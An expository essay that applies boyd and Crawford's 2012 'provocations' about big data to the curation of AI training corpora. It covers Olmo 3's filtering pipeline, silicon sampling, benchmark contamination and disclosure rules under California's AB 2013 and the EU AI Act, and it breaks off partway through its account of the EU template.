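# Critical questions for AI training data: sources, curation, exclusion and the motives of curators

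## The six provocations of 2012 and the making of a training corpus

A training corpus is all the text, images and other material that a generative AI model learns from. People choose its sources, write the programs that discard most of the collected material, and decide how much weight each source gets. These choices largely determine what a model can do. For example, a model that has seen no computer code will struggle to write any. For this reason GenLaw, a project on generative AI and the law, calls training datasets "manufactured objects".

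Scholars were asking how large data sets are made and what conclusions they support before today's generative models existed. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, danah boyd and Kate Crawford (2012) made six critical claims, which they called provocations, about research on "big data".

### The essay and its readers

Both authors worked at Microsoft Research. They describe themselves as social scientists and media scholars in regular conversation with computer scientists. They seem to have had those computer scientists in mind as readers, since they write that some of the pitfalls they list may look obvious to a social scientist but surprise people from other disciplines. They first presented the essay at an Oxford Internet Institute symposium in September 2011, under the title *Six Provocations for Big Data*. boyd announced it on the blog of the Social Media Collective, a Microsoft Research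 group, and wrote that the two had set out to question assumptions and biases in the rhetoric around Big Data. So they were questioning claims about large data sets at least as much as the data sets themselves.

That shows in their definition. They write "Big Data" with capitals to mark a phenomenon, and they don't think size defines it. All the tweets on one topic make a smaller data set than a national census, yet people called the tweets Big Data and the census just a census. The phenomenon, for them, is an interplay of three things:

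- Technology: the computing power and algorithms with which people gather, link and compare large data sets.
- Analysis: the search for patterns in those data sets, in order to make economic, social, technical and legal claims.
- Mythology: the widespread belief that large data sets give access to a higher form of knowledge, with an "aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy".

Mythology is the unusual item, and much of the essay is an attack on it.

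### The six provocations

"Big Data changes the definition of knowledge" is the broadest of the six. Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, had argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that researchers could now track what people do without a theory of why they do it: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." boyd and Crawford reject this. They compare research tools to Henry Ford's assembly line, which broke skilled work into simple steps, used specialised tools that fixed in advance what a worker could do, and in time changed how people understood work itself. Research tools have similar limits built in. For example, Twitter and Facebook had very poor archives and search functions, which made older material hard or impossible to reach, so scholars tended to study recent events such as elections or television finales. The example shows that a tool can narrow the choice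 of subject, but not that it changes the definition of knowledge, and it doesn't refute Anderson. Most of the case against him comes under the next two headings.

Under "Claims to objectivity and accuracy are misleading", boyd and Crawford argue that somebody has to decide what to count before there are any numbers. Researchers "clean" their data by choosing which attributes and variables to count and ignoring the rest, a process they call inherently subjective. Even a mathematically sound model requires interpretation before and after it is used, though boyd and Crawford don't consider all interpretations equally good. They add that data from internet sources are prone to outages and losses, and that combining several sources makes these gaps larger.

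Their example comes from the investment researcher David Leinweber, who showed a strong statistical association between yearly changes in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, and butter production in Bangladesh. CBS News reports that he sifted through a United Nations disc with economic data on 140 countries, and that Bangladeshi butter "explained" 75 percent of the variation in the index. Leinweber meant the exercise as a warning. He republished it as *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (2007), which describes the example as a "totally bogus application of data mining in finance". A large enough search will turn up such associations by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated series against the index, and accepts any link that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, about 50 will pass.

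The butter example is about searching, though, not cleaning. Leinweber could have cleaned his data however he liked and still have found some absurd match. A case in which cleaning changes the answer appears later, in the provocation about size.

"Bigger data are not always better data" is an argument about samples, and nearly all its examples come from Twitter (now X). News reports often described Twitter studies as covering millions of "people", but some people had several accounts, some accounts were shared by several people, and others were bots. Many people also read Twitter without an account, and the company reported that 40 percent of active users signed in only to read.

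Access made the sampling problem worse, because Twitter gave outsiders streams of different sizes. The "firehose" in theory held every public tweet, although some were missing, and only a handful of companies could use it. Most researchers used the "gardenhose", roughly 10 percent of public tweets, or the "spritzer", roughly 1 percent, and could not tell how Twitter had selected either. A random tenth would support conclusions about all public tweets, but the first few thousand tweets of every hour would not. Collecting more tweets in the same way doesn't help, since a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. Cleaning matters too, because if Twitter removes tweets that refer to pornography or contain spam before anyone else sees the stream, every count of what people tweet about will be wrong, however large the sample.

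boyd and Crawford also defend very small studies. The information scholar Tiffany Veinot followed a single worker, a vault inspector at a hydroelectric utility, and learned things about how blue-collar workers use information that millions of Facebook accounts would not have shown. The size of the data, they conclude, should fit the question.

"Taken out of context, Big Data loses its meaning" concerns the differences between kinds of social network. Sociologists had long used surveys, interviews and observation to map personal networks, the relationships that people keep up. Social media gave researchers two substitutes that were easier to collect. An articulated network consists of the contacts someone lists, such as Facebook friends or an address book. A behavioural network consists of traces of contact, such as who texts whom or whose phones are in the same place. Researchers can draw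 all three as the same kind of graph, with dots for people and lines for ties, which hides the differences between them. If phone data suggest that workers spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, it would be a mistake to infer that the colleagues matter more. boyd and Crawford still see value in such abstractions. They say that context is hard to interpret at scale and harder to keep after researchers reduce the data to fit a model, but they offer no method for keeping it.

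The fifth provocation, "Just because it is accessible does not make it ethical", begins with a case from 2006. A Harvard-based research group started collecting the Facebook profiles of 1,700 college students, without their knowledge, to see how their interests and friendships changed over time. The group later released the supposedly anonymous data, and other researchers soon found that they could de-anonymise parts of it.

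Even so, boyd and Crawford concede that it may be unreasonable to ask a researcher to get permission from everyone who posts a tweet. They ask instead for accountability to the field and to the people in the data. Accountability in their sense is broader than privacy and applies even where nobody expected to be private. Someone sitting in a park is in public but isn't seeking attention, and they think the same is true of much of what people post. They also don't trust ethics boards to settle the matter, since many boards don't understand how researchers mine and anonymise large data sets. They ask what informed consent would look like at this scale but don't answer the question.

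"Limited access to Big Data creates new digital divides" concerns inequality among researchers. Only the social media companies held very large sets of social data. Some refused access, some sold it, and some gave small data sets to universities. Rich universities could buy access, and their students were the most likely to be invited to work inside the companies. boyd and Crawford call those with access the Big Data rich and those without it the Big Data poor. They also see a divide in skills, which was gendered because most researchers with computational training were men.

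People without access to the data can neither reproduce nor evaluate the findings of those who have it. Researchers who depend on a company's permission also have a reason to avoid questions that the company would dislike. The essay documents no case of researchers doing so, though the incentive is plausible. It also reports that Jimmy Lin, a professor then on an industrial sabbatical at Twitter, argued that academics should not bother with research that industry "can do better".

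### How developers make a training corpus

Most of the essay's examples come from social media, and in nearly all of them a researcher analyses data to draw conclusions about people. Developers of generative models instead collect data so that a program can learn to produce text or images. They have their own procedure, and some of its vocabulary needs explaining first.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, and a crawl is the set of pages it fetches. The pool is everything a developer has collected before applying any filter. Curation means all the decisions that turn a pool into a corpus: selecting, filtering, removing duplicates and weighting sources. A curator is any person, organisation or program that makes or carries out those decisions.

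Developers measure text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. The tokenizer for the language model Motif 3, for example, lets a single token span several words, so the same text yields fewer tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) therefore gives the size of the corpus as about 12.5 trillion tokens "measured with the Motif tokenizer".

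According to GenLaw, early research collections of language came from literature, news and government records, and skilled annotators often marked the grammar by hand. In the 2010s researchers found that bigger datasets produced better models and that annotations were unnecessary, so they began scraping the web. Curators now first choose which whole sources to include, then use automatic filters to remove individual items.

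Few developers publish enough to let an outsider follow the whole process. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does so for its Olmo models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give counts for nearly every step. Their web text started as 104 releases of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and shrank like this:

| Step | Web documents left |
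|---|---|
| Collection | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters and language detection | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the final mix. (Ettinger and colleagues use "pool" for the cleaned text that they had left before mixing. In the wider sense defined above, their web pool was the 252.6 billion documents.)

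**Text extraction** comes before any of the filters. A web page is code, with menus, scripts and layout instructions around the writing, and a program has to pull out the text. The team separately crawled 238 million PDF files, for which the program has to recognise the words on each page. When the main program failed, a simpler one took over, and the team discarded any PDF that needed the simpler one on more than one page in 250.

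Language detection and filtering account for the largest drop in the table. A small classifier predicted the language of each web page, and the team kept only pages with English text. Other rules removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition.

**Removal of duplicates** matters because the web repeats itself: crawlers visit the same site many times, and sites copy each other. For exact copies, the program computes a short fingerprint of each document and compares the fingerprints. This step alone removed 67 percent of what was left. For near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, the program first groups documents that look alike and then checks each pair. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity,

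$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short text fragments in the two documents. It is 1 if they share every fragment and 0 if they share none. A last pass looked inside documents for any passage of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, and cut most of the repeats.

Removing duplicates discards information, since pages with many copies tend to be of somewhat higher quality, as Ettinger and colleagues note. They removed the duplicates anyway, then added some repetition back by duplicating documents that their quality classifier had scored highly.

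**Mixing** means choosing how much of each source to train on. Web pages made up 76 percent of Olmo 3's final 5.9 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 14 percent, code 7 percent, and mathematical web pages and papers most of the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04 percent. The shares depended on more than how much text was available. The team had 137 billion tokens of code and used 409 billion, so the model trained on each piece of code three times on average, but the team left out about a third of the encyclopedia text.

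To find the shares, the team trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and tested them all on a set of tasks. They fitted a statistical model to predict the test results from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often any source could repeat. For web text, the search led them to greatly increase the share of science, mathematics and software. "Best" here means best on the tasks the team had picked. Small models also don't always give the same results as large ones, a difficulty GenLaw raises about experiments of this kind.

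### From corpus to model

The model then learns from the corpus in a stage called pretraining. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the objective as

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a token, the $k$ tokens before it are its context, and $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The model assigns a probability to each token in the corpus given its context, and training adjusts $\Theta$ to raise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Each token adds one term to the sum, so a source that provides 76 percent of the tokens provides 76 percent of the terms, which is why the mixing shares matter so much.

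A pretrained model does little more than continue text, so developers train it further on much smaller collections. Olmo 3 first went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, with extra code, mathematics and question-answering, and some worked examples of instructions and reasoning. Next comes supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates good answers to requests. Some of these examples come from people. van Duijn and colleagues mention WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Other examples are synthetic, with a larger model writing both the instructions and the responses to fill gaps or add volume.

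In preference tuning, people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, though developers increasingly have another model judge the answers. When a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical solution or a program that must compile, the model can learn by trial and error, with a reward of +1 or −1 from the checker.

Other models can shape the final model even more directly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them.

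### Present-day scale

DeepSeek pretrained the two models in that series on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Olmo 3. Public figures for closed models are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document that European law requires, puts the model's text data in the band "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three on the form. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that language model datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, and that Common Crawl holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

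If a token is about three quarters of an English word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need close to 190,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens. No curator reads the corpus, and even much smaller collections can surprise the people who use them. One of the researchers behind GenLaw spent days trying to find out why a model trained on Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, kept producing gibberish. The gibberish was chess moves, which the model had learned from the 18 million characters of chess notation in the books.

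## Which questions carry over to training corpora

The warnings from boyd and Crawford need some adjustment to apply to a training corpus, because a developer training a language model has a different purpose from the researchers they criticised.

Both authors have since turned to AI, which boyd sees as largely the same subject under a new name. In an interview, *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), she explains that the term was "bigdata" when she founded the research institute Data & Society and is now "AI". She says little there about training sets, but she thinks many of her fellow critics wrongly treat the effects of AI as inevitable, just as the tech industry does. If she is right, a critic shouldn't assume that a corpus is harmful any more than a developer should assume that it is neutral.

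In 2017 Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen began looking through hundreds of training sets, at first by scrolling through spreadsheets and thousands of images. In her essay on generative AI, *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Crawford asks who and what the datasets represent, who profits from them and at whose expense, and what will happen as models learn from the output of other models. She also complains that AI's pursuit of scale has produced datasets with "little to no curation at all". That may be true of the image collections she had in mind, but it doesn't describe the training data for Olmo 3, whose developers discarded about 79 of every 80 web documents. The main question about a corpus like that is who curated it, and how.

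### Eight questions and four grades

The six provocations yield eight questions about a training corpus:

| Provocation of 2012 | Questions for a training corpus |
|---|---|
| Big Data changes the definition of knowledge | 1. What did the curators want the model to do well, and how did that shape the corpus? |
| Claims to objectivity and accuracy are misleading | 2. Where did the material come from? 3. Who or what decided which documents to keep, and by what rule? |
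| Bigger data are not always better data | 4. Did more data make the model better? 5. Which people, languages and subjects are missing? |
| Taken out of context, Big Data loses its meaning | 6. What did the documents lose on their way into the corpus? |
| Just because it is accessible does not make it ethical | 7. Did the people who made the material, or who appear in it, agree to this use, and could they refuse? |
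| Limited access to Big Data creates new digital divides | 8. What has the developer published, and who can examine the corpus itself? |

The evidence for an answer can be anything from a company's word to a file that anyone can download. Four grades keep these apart:

- Stated: a public document gives the answer, but outsiders cannot verify it. For example, in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the company writes that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts". Nobody outside Anthropic can look for them in the corpus.
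- Checkable: outsiders can verify the answer against the data or the code. Apertus, a family of language models led by two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre, is the main example. Anyone can download all the datasets used to train it, and Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, link to a list of their versions and licences.
- Inferred: the answer rests on outside studies, court records or interviews. Anthropic names no websites that it crawled, but Reddit sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, as AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review of such summaries, points out. A lawsuit gives one side's allegation, so this is weak evidence.
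- Unanswered: no public evidence settles the question. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company describes its data as multilingual "with strong English coverage", but gives no percentage for English or any other language.

"Checkable" means that somebody could check an answer, not that anybody has. The first Apertus models alone learned from 15 trillion tokens.

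### How well each provocation transfers

The provocation about objectivity carries over most easily. boyd and Crawford had to persuade readers that cleaning a data set involves judgement. With a training corpus this is plain, since somebody wrote the filters and set the thresholds. But unlike most Twitter researchers, developers can defend their choices by testing them. If a model trained on the filtered data does better on a set of tasks, they have a reason to keep the filter.

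That defence depends on the quality of the tests. Developers use benchmarks, sets of tasks with known answers, and copies of these tasks can end up in the corpus. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. One problem contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and supplies the rest exactly, the problem was very likely in its training data. The paper also cites a test in which a small model, Qwen-1.8B, could reproduce five-token sequences from 223 of the problems without error. A high score on problems like these may show only that the model has memorised them.

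The provocation about knowledge needs the most rewriting, because Crawford's claim that training datasets "determine the boundaries of what is known and unknown" is too strong for current models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that the model has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Those solutions could not have been in the training corpus. The comparison with Ford's specialised tools carries over better. Developers choose a mixture of data with certain jobs in mind, and the model will tend to be good at those jobs, which is why question 1 is about purpose.

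The question about context generally carries over to training corpora, though the essay's main example, the difference between kinds of social network, has no obvious counterpart there. During pretraining, a model can use only the context that remains in the text. If an extraction program removes the name of a satirical website from the top of an article, the article may look like real news.

The ethical risks are greater for training corpora. A study of tweets might expose the people who wrote them. A generative model can do that and can also compete with the people whose work it learned from. Crawford notes that illustrators, photographers and programmers are suing AI companies. But boyd and Crawford already doubted that it was reasonable to ask everyone for permission to study their tweets, and asking everyone whose work is in a training corpus is even less practical.

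The divide over access remains, but it has changed. In 2012 the social media companies held the data, and outsiders wanted it to study people. Now anyone can download Common Crawl, but outsiders usually don't know which parts of it a developer kept, and they want to know mainly to understand the model.

That leaves the provocation about size. Whether more data helps is a question for experiments. The argument about samples is harder to transfer.

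### Is representativeness the right standard?

Researchers who count tweets to learn what people think need a fair sample of those people. Developers could fairly object that a training corpus doesn't need to be representative, because they aren't using it to estimate anything about a population. For example, Olmo 3 trained on each piece of code three times on average, which is a sensible way to teach a model to program, though such repetition would make no sense in a sample of human writing.

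It's also unclear what a corpus ought to represent. A faithful sample of the web would be full of spam and duplicates, while a faithful sample of humanity would need text from people who have never published any. Even boyd defends some uses of skewed data. She told Doyuran that Twitter "was never a representative sample", but that it let her gauge the mood of many different groups.

I think the objection succeeds against the demand that every corpus should mirror a population.

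 It is less convincing as a reason to stop asking what a corpus contains, because pretraining pulls a model towards the proportions in its data. Suppose that a phrase $c$ occurs $n$ times in the corpus, and that the word $w$ follows it $n_w$ times. If each word is one token, these occurrences contribute

$$\sum_w n_w \log P(w \mid c)$$

to the sum that training tries to raise. This expression is largest when $P(w \mid c) = n_w / n$, so the best-fitting model copies the proportions in the corpus. If "for breakfast we had" occurs 1,000 times, followed 900 times by "toast" and 100 times by "rice", the model should give toast a probability of 90 percent, whatever most people in the world eat.

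Real models only approximate this. Most long phrases occur once or never, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and later training changes its answers further. A user can also change the likely answer by mentioning that the breakfast was in Manila, but without such a detail the model will tend to give the answer that was common in the corpus.

The objection also assumes that developers can tell whether a model works without deciding whose judgement counts. Stoltz and colleagues examine a moral judgement task in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, in which a model has to classify the behaviour in a short scenario as wrong or not wrong. The scenarios came from Reddit and paid crowdworkers, and the "correct" answers were those that crowdworkers agreed on. Five to seven crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain seem to have judged each scenario, followed later by ten in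 India. A developer who selects data to raise this score adopts the moral views of a very small sample of people.

A corpus can be unrepresentative and still suit its purpose, but its gaps suggest where the model will do badly and for whom. Question 5 is therefore about what is missing rather than whether the corpus is representative.

### Language models as instruments for studying society

The original sampling problem fully applies when researchers use a language model in place of survey respondents, a method called silicon sampling. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 40-year-old nurse in Ohio, and asks it to answer a survey question as that person would. The researcher repeats this for many invented people and tallies the answers as if they came from a real survey, so the result is a claim about a population. With a closed model, the researcher knows even less about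 the source than the Twitter researchers did, because both the corpus and the later training are secret.

Accuracy can vary a lot between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an earlier study of public opinion in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which simulation was more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. One would expect this pattern if the corpus held less text by or about Malay Singaporeans, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

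If half of a population wants higher taxes and half wants stricter policing, a simulation could match both figures and still be wrong about whether these are the same people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how well simulated respondents covered the combinations of answers that real people gave in two surveys. No model did as well as a human sample. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a crude baseline that drew the answer to each question independently of the others. After their totals for each question were corrected, the models beat that baseline, but not a simple statistical model that also captured how answers go together.

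One possible reason is that models fall back on stereotypes of whole countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) argues this based on data from the European Social Survey.

Researchers usually blame such failures on gaps in the training data or on bias from later training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may describe the spread of opinion fairly well when asked directly, yet fail to reproduce that spread when it answers many times as individual people. In three model families, this failure grew with each stage of training after pretraining. Even a perfectly representative corpus would therefore not guarantee representative answers.

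Social scientists also use language models for simpler tasks, such as sorting documents by topic, where the training corpus matters less. Stoltz and colleagues recommend that researchers label a subset of their documents by hand and compare the model's labels with their own. This measures the model's errors on the researchers' own material, whatever causes them. The equivalent check for simulated respondents is a survey of real people, an expense that silicon sampling was supposed to avoid. A researcher could survey people on some questions and simulate answers to the rest, but would have to assume that the model is about as accurate on both sets.

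They also advise researchers to start with open models. A company can withdraw or change a closed model, and then nobody can repeat the study with the same model. Other researchers have found that OpenAI's models may change even within one version.

### Eight provocations for generative AI

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to update the 2012 essay. It uses the essay's format to make eight claims about generative AI. It explicitly links only the claim about bigger models to a particular claim in the original, so the other matches below are approximate.

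| Provocation of 2025 | Closest provocation of 2012 |
|---|---|
| Models make words, but people make meaning | None |
| AI requires an understanding of culture | None |
| AI can never be "representative" | Bigger data are not always better data |
| Bigger models are not always better models | Bigger data are not always better data |
| Not all training data is equivalent | Taken out of context, Big Data loses its meaning |
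| Openness is not an easy fix | Just because it is accessible does not make it ethical |
| Limited access to compute enables corporate capture | Limited access to Big Data creates new digital divides |
| AI universalism creates narrow human subjects | Big Data changes the definition of knowledge, in part |

The claim about meaning is a useful warning about a model's output, but it doesn't suggest a question about the corpus. Klein and colleagues draw on the literary theorist Roland Barthes, who held that a text gets its meaning from its readers, not from its author's intention. Readers can therefore find meaning that nobody intended in fluent text, and mistake it for knowledge.

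Their point about culture does apply to curation. They complain that AI researchers tend to equate culture with a nationality, language or religion. In the humanities, the word also covers the works people make, such as poems and newspapers. A corpus could contain plenty of text in a language but almost none of its literature, and a count of tokens per language would not reveal this.

Klein and colleagues' claim about universalism is the most sweeping. They argue that AI companies turn human expression into "content" and then present statistical patterns in it as universal knowledge. It's hard to say what evidence would count against this claim.

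Klein and colleagues take a more specific position on openness, which complicates question 7. They write that the easy answer would be to let people control whether their creative work goes into a corpus, but if a community's work stays out, future researchers cannot use the model to learn about that community. They leave the question open, though they insist that writers and artists must still be able to make their art and receive fair pay for it.

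On access, they identify computing power, rather than data, as the scarce resource, and write that even universities and governments struggle to take part. Apertus is a partial counterexample, since public institutions trained its larger, 70-billion-parameter version on a public supercomputer. Still, Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models trail those whose developers release the finished model but not the data.

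Klein and colleagues use "never representative" to mean that current corpora have gaps and that more collecting can't fill all of them, because some people left no records or others destroyed their records. They take their examples from historians of slavery, such as Jessica Marie Johnson, a co-author of the paper, who borrows the idea of a "null value" from databases. A null marks an entry as unknown instead of leaving it out or filling it with a guess. Klein and colleagues also argue that every dataset reflects somebody's perspective, because people choose what to collect and how to label it. They want developers to document those perspectives and look for ways to mark what is missing.

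Part of this argument confuses completeness with representativeness. Historians will never have all the evidence about the past, but a sample doesn't have to be complete to be representative. A random sample of 1,000 voters can represent millions. But random sampling requires a way to reach every member of the population, and no list exists of everything that people have said or written, so the conclusion seems right for a general corpus. It doesn't hold for narrower targets. For example, a random sample from a newspaper's complete archive could represent what that newspaper printed.

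Some corpora are more skewed than others. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, which Crawford co-edited, Ciston writes that there is "no ideal dataset", but offers practical questions for each stage of a dataset's use. One question is how users will find out if a dataset's makers withdraw it. The guide describes research that traced six popular datasets still in use after their withdrawal.

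### Are bigger models better?

In January 2025, Klein and colleagues wrote that a growing number of studies find that more data, parameters and computing power "no longer lead to more accurate output". They recommended smaller models trained on carefully chosen data for precise tasks, and called building artificial general intelligence a "fool's errand".

This has held up badly as a forecast. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI describes it as the most advanced model for software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. A single system that does well in so many fields is much closer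 to general intelligence than Klein and colleagues expected.

These results show that large-scale training was still producing better models well after January 2025. They don't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and a developer can use more computing power without adding parameters.

The literal claim, that bigger models are not *always* better, is much easier to defend. Stoltz and colleagues cite several studies in which smaller or older models matched or beat larger ones on particular tasks, and note that even searching for words from a list can sometimes work better than a language model. Small models are also easier to store. At 32 bits per parameter, a common precision, the smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, needs about 32 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one about 280. A researcher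 can keep the smaller model on an ordinary workstation and run the same version years later.

Some research needs a narrow corpus. Klein and colleagues mention a project by the literary scholar Ted Underwood and others to train a model only on English writing from the nineteenth century, for experiments on the past. A larger model also trained on later writing would be worse for this, because knowledge of later events could shape its output. But Underwood's model can be trained only on writing that survived, so historians who use it to study nineteenth-century opinion will face the sampling problem again.

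## What developers publish and who may inspect the data

Outsiders can follow the filtering of Olmo 3 because its developers released the counts. Most developers release much less. They choose what to include in a datasheet or system card, but California legislators and EU officials have listed topics that developers must cover.

### Datasheets, dataset papers and system cards

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, use and maintenance. Timnit Gebru and six colleagues, including Kate Crawford, proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modeling it on the sheets that electronics makers supply with their components. Developers rarely answer some of these questions elsewhere, such as who paid for the dataset and which uses its creators would advise against.

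Datasheets are generally voluntary, and whoever fills one in can leave questions blank. But anyone who has the data can write one. In 2021 Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that Google had used to train BERT, an early language model. They found thousands of duplicates and evidence that the collection broke many books' copyright terms. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-6 Astra, because they don't have its training data.

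In a dataset paper, researchers explain how they built a corpus, often describing the filters in more detail than a datasheet can. Many developers of open models put this material in the model's technical report, as the Olmo 3 team did. Either document is usually easiest to find on the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Peer reviewers may read the paper but rarely inspect the data.

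A system card is a report, mainly on safety tests, that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) has more than 100 pages but only a few paragraphs on the training data. A reader can expect to learn when the data ends and what broad kinds of source it came from. With a closed model, all of this would count only as "stated".

### California's AB 2013

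California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024. It requires anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use in the state to post documentation of the training data on their own website. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, whether free or paid, and developers must post again before each new release or substantial modification. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, has twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

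- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and when it first used them.
- Content: how many data points the datasets contain, what types they are, and whether the developer used synthetic data.
- Rights: whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
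- Purpose and processing: how the datasets further the purpose of the system, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces a broad definition of "training" that includes testing, validating and fine-tuning. The law's narrow exemptions cover systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

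The weak point of California's AB 2013 is the phrase "high-level summary". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law doesn't define "high-level", protect trade secrets or provide a compliance mechanism. Another firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, says legislators used the phrase to replace a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. It asks whether a developer could now comply by listing sources without linking any of them to a dataset, and says this would arguably defeat the law's purpose.

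Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems under broad headings, such as public material and data from partners, and that the company says it began collecting around 2018. A reader therefore can't tell which data went into GPT-6 Astra and which went only into older models.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. Searching for a developer's name with "Civil Code section 3111", which now contains the requirement, can help readers find a disclosure.

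### The EU template, part by part

The European Union's version is much more specific. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The obligation began on 2 August 2025, nine days after the Commission published the form, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, could enforce the rule from 2 August 2026.

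A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

**General information** is the first of the summary's three parts. The provider gives its contact details and those of its EU representative, if it needs one. It then names the models the summary covers and the date each went on the market. A company that has modified someone else's model names the original and describes only the data it added.

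The provider also says which types of data it used, describes the content of each type, and ticks one of three boxes for size:

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
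| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

These bands are very wide. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same middle band as a corpus of 2 billion, and the 15 trillion tokens of the first Apertus models would fall in the same top band as DeepSeek's 33 trillion. For text, a provider may instead give an approximate size in another unit. The figure covers data after pre-processing, so readers can't tell from it how much the provider collected and then discarded.

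The rest of this part covers the latest date of data collection, whether the model continues to learn from new data, and the languages in the corpus, especially official EU languages. Providers should mention other characteristics, such as the countries or groups of people covered, only where that information is relevant and readily available.

**The list of data sources** has six sections. The most detailed concern public datasets and crawled pages.

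Public datasets are third-party collections that anyone can download for free, including releases of Common Crawl. The provider must name and link to every "large" one and, if it used only part of a dataset, describe its general approach to selecting that part. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets of that type used in training, measured after filtering. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only those that supplied more than 300 billion, and could cover the others in a general description. A provider that gave Wikipedia as small a share as the Olmo 3 team did could use it without naming it.

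The requirements are lighter for private data. A provider with commercial licences only has to say so and tick the types of data involved. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts, but a publisher can sign one without telling the author. The provider must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known, and may otherwise describe them in general terms.

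The section on crawling covers pages fetched by the provider or on its behalf. The provider must name the crawlers, explain their purpose and give the period of collection. It must also describe how they behave, for example at paywalls and when a site has a robots.txt file, where the site's owner states which pages crawlers may fetch. The provider then describes the kinds of website and content.

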